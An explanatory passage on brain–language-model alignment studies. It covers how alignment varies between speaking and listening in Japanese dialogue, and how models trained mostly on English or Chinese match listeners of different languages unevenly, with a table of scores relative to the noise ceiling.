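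Most language use isn't silent reading or listening, either. In *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?*, Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino (2026) used fMRI recordings of seven Japanese speakers talking freely with someone outside the scanner about subjects such as their families and happy moments. The researchers used three models adapted to Japanese to predict brain activity from what each participant said and, separately, from what the other person said.

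As in earlier studies with stories, the middle layers matched brain activity in conversation best on average, and including more of the preceding conversation improved the match. But in some regions the match was consistently high across layers. This was true of the areas that control movement and the angular gyrus during speaking, and of auditory areas during listening. In the primary auditory cortex, the match for listening tended to rise again in the last layers. Researchers who match a layer to a region therefore have to specify what the person was doing. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) extends the comparison to creative thinking, but studies that go beyond conversation are still much rarer than those with stories.

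The language of the recordings matters even more. Guo and colleagues tested seven models on recordings of 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. Two of the models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B, have the same design and size but learned from different mixtures of languages. The table gives their scores relative to the noise ceiling, along with those of a multilingual model, XLM-R:

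| | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B (about 90% English) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B (about 55% Chinese) | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The brain recordings for each language came from a different institution, so differences between scanners could affect the scores. But those differences can't easily explain the reversal, because both models were scored against the same recordings. The most likely cause is the training text, although the two models' data may also have differed in quality.

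This complicates the many studies that rely on English. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite work that found the language network in much the same place in speakers of 45 languages, but a model's match with it clearly varies by language. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, warn that results from a few widely studied languages may reflect those languages or their writing systems rather than language in general. Reading difficulties, for instance, involve partly different brain circuits in people who read an alphabet and people who read Chinese characters. If researchers had tested only English listeners, they might have concluded that LLaMA-2 represents language much more as people do than Baichuan2 does, whereas with only Chinese listeners they would have concluded the opposite.
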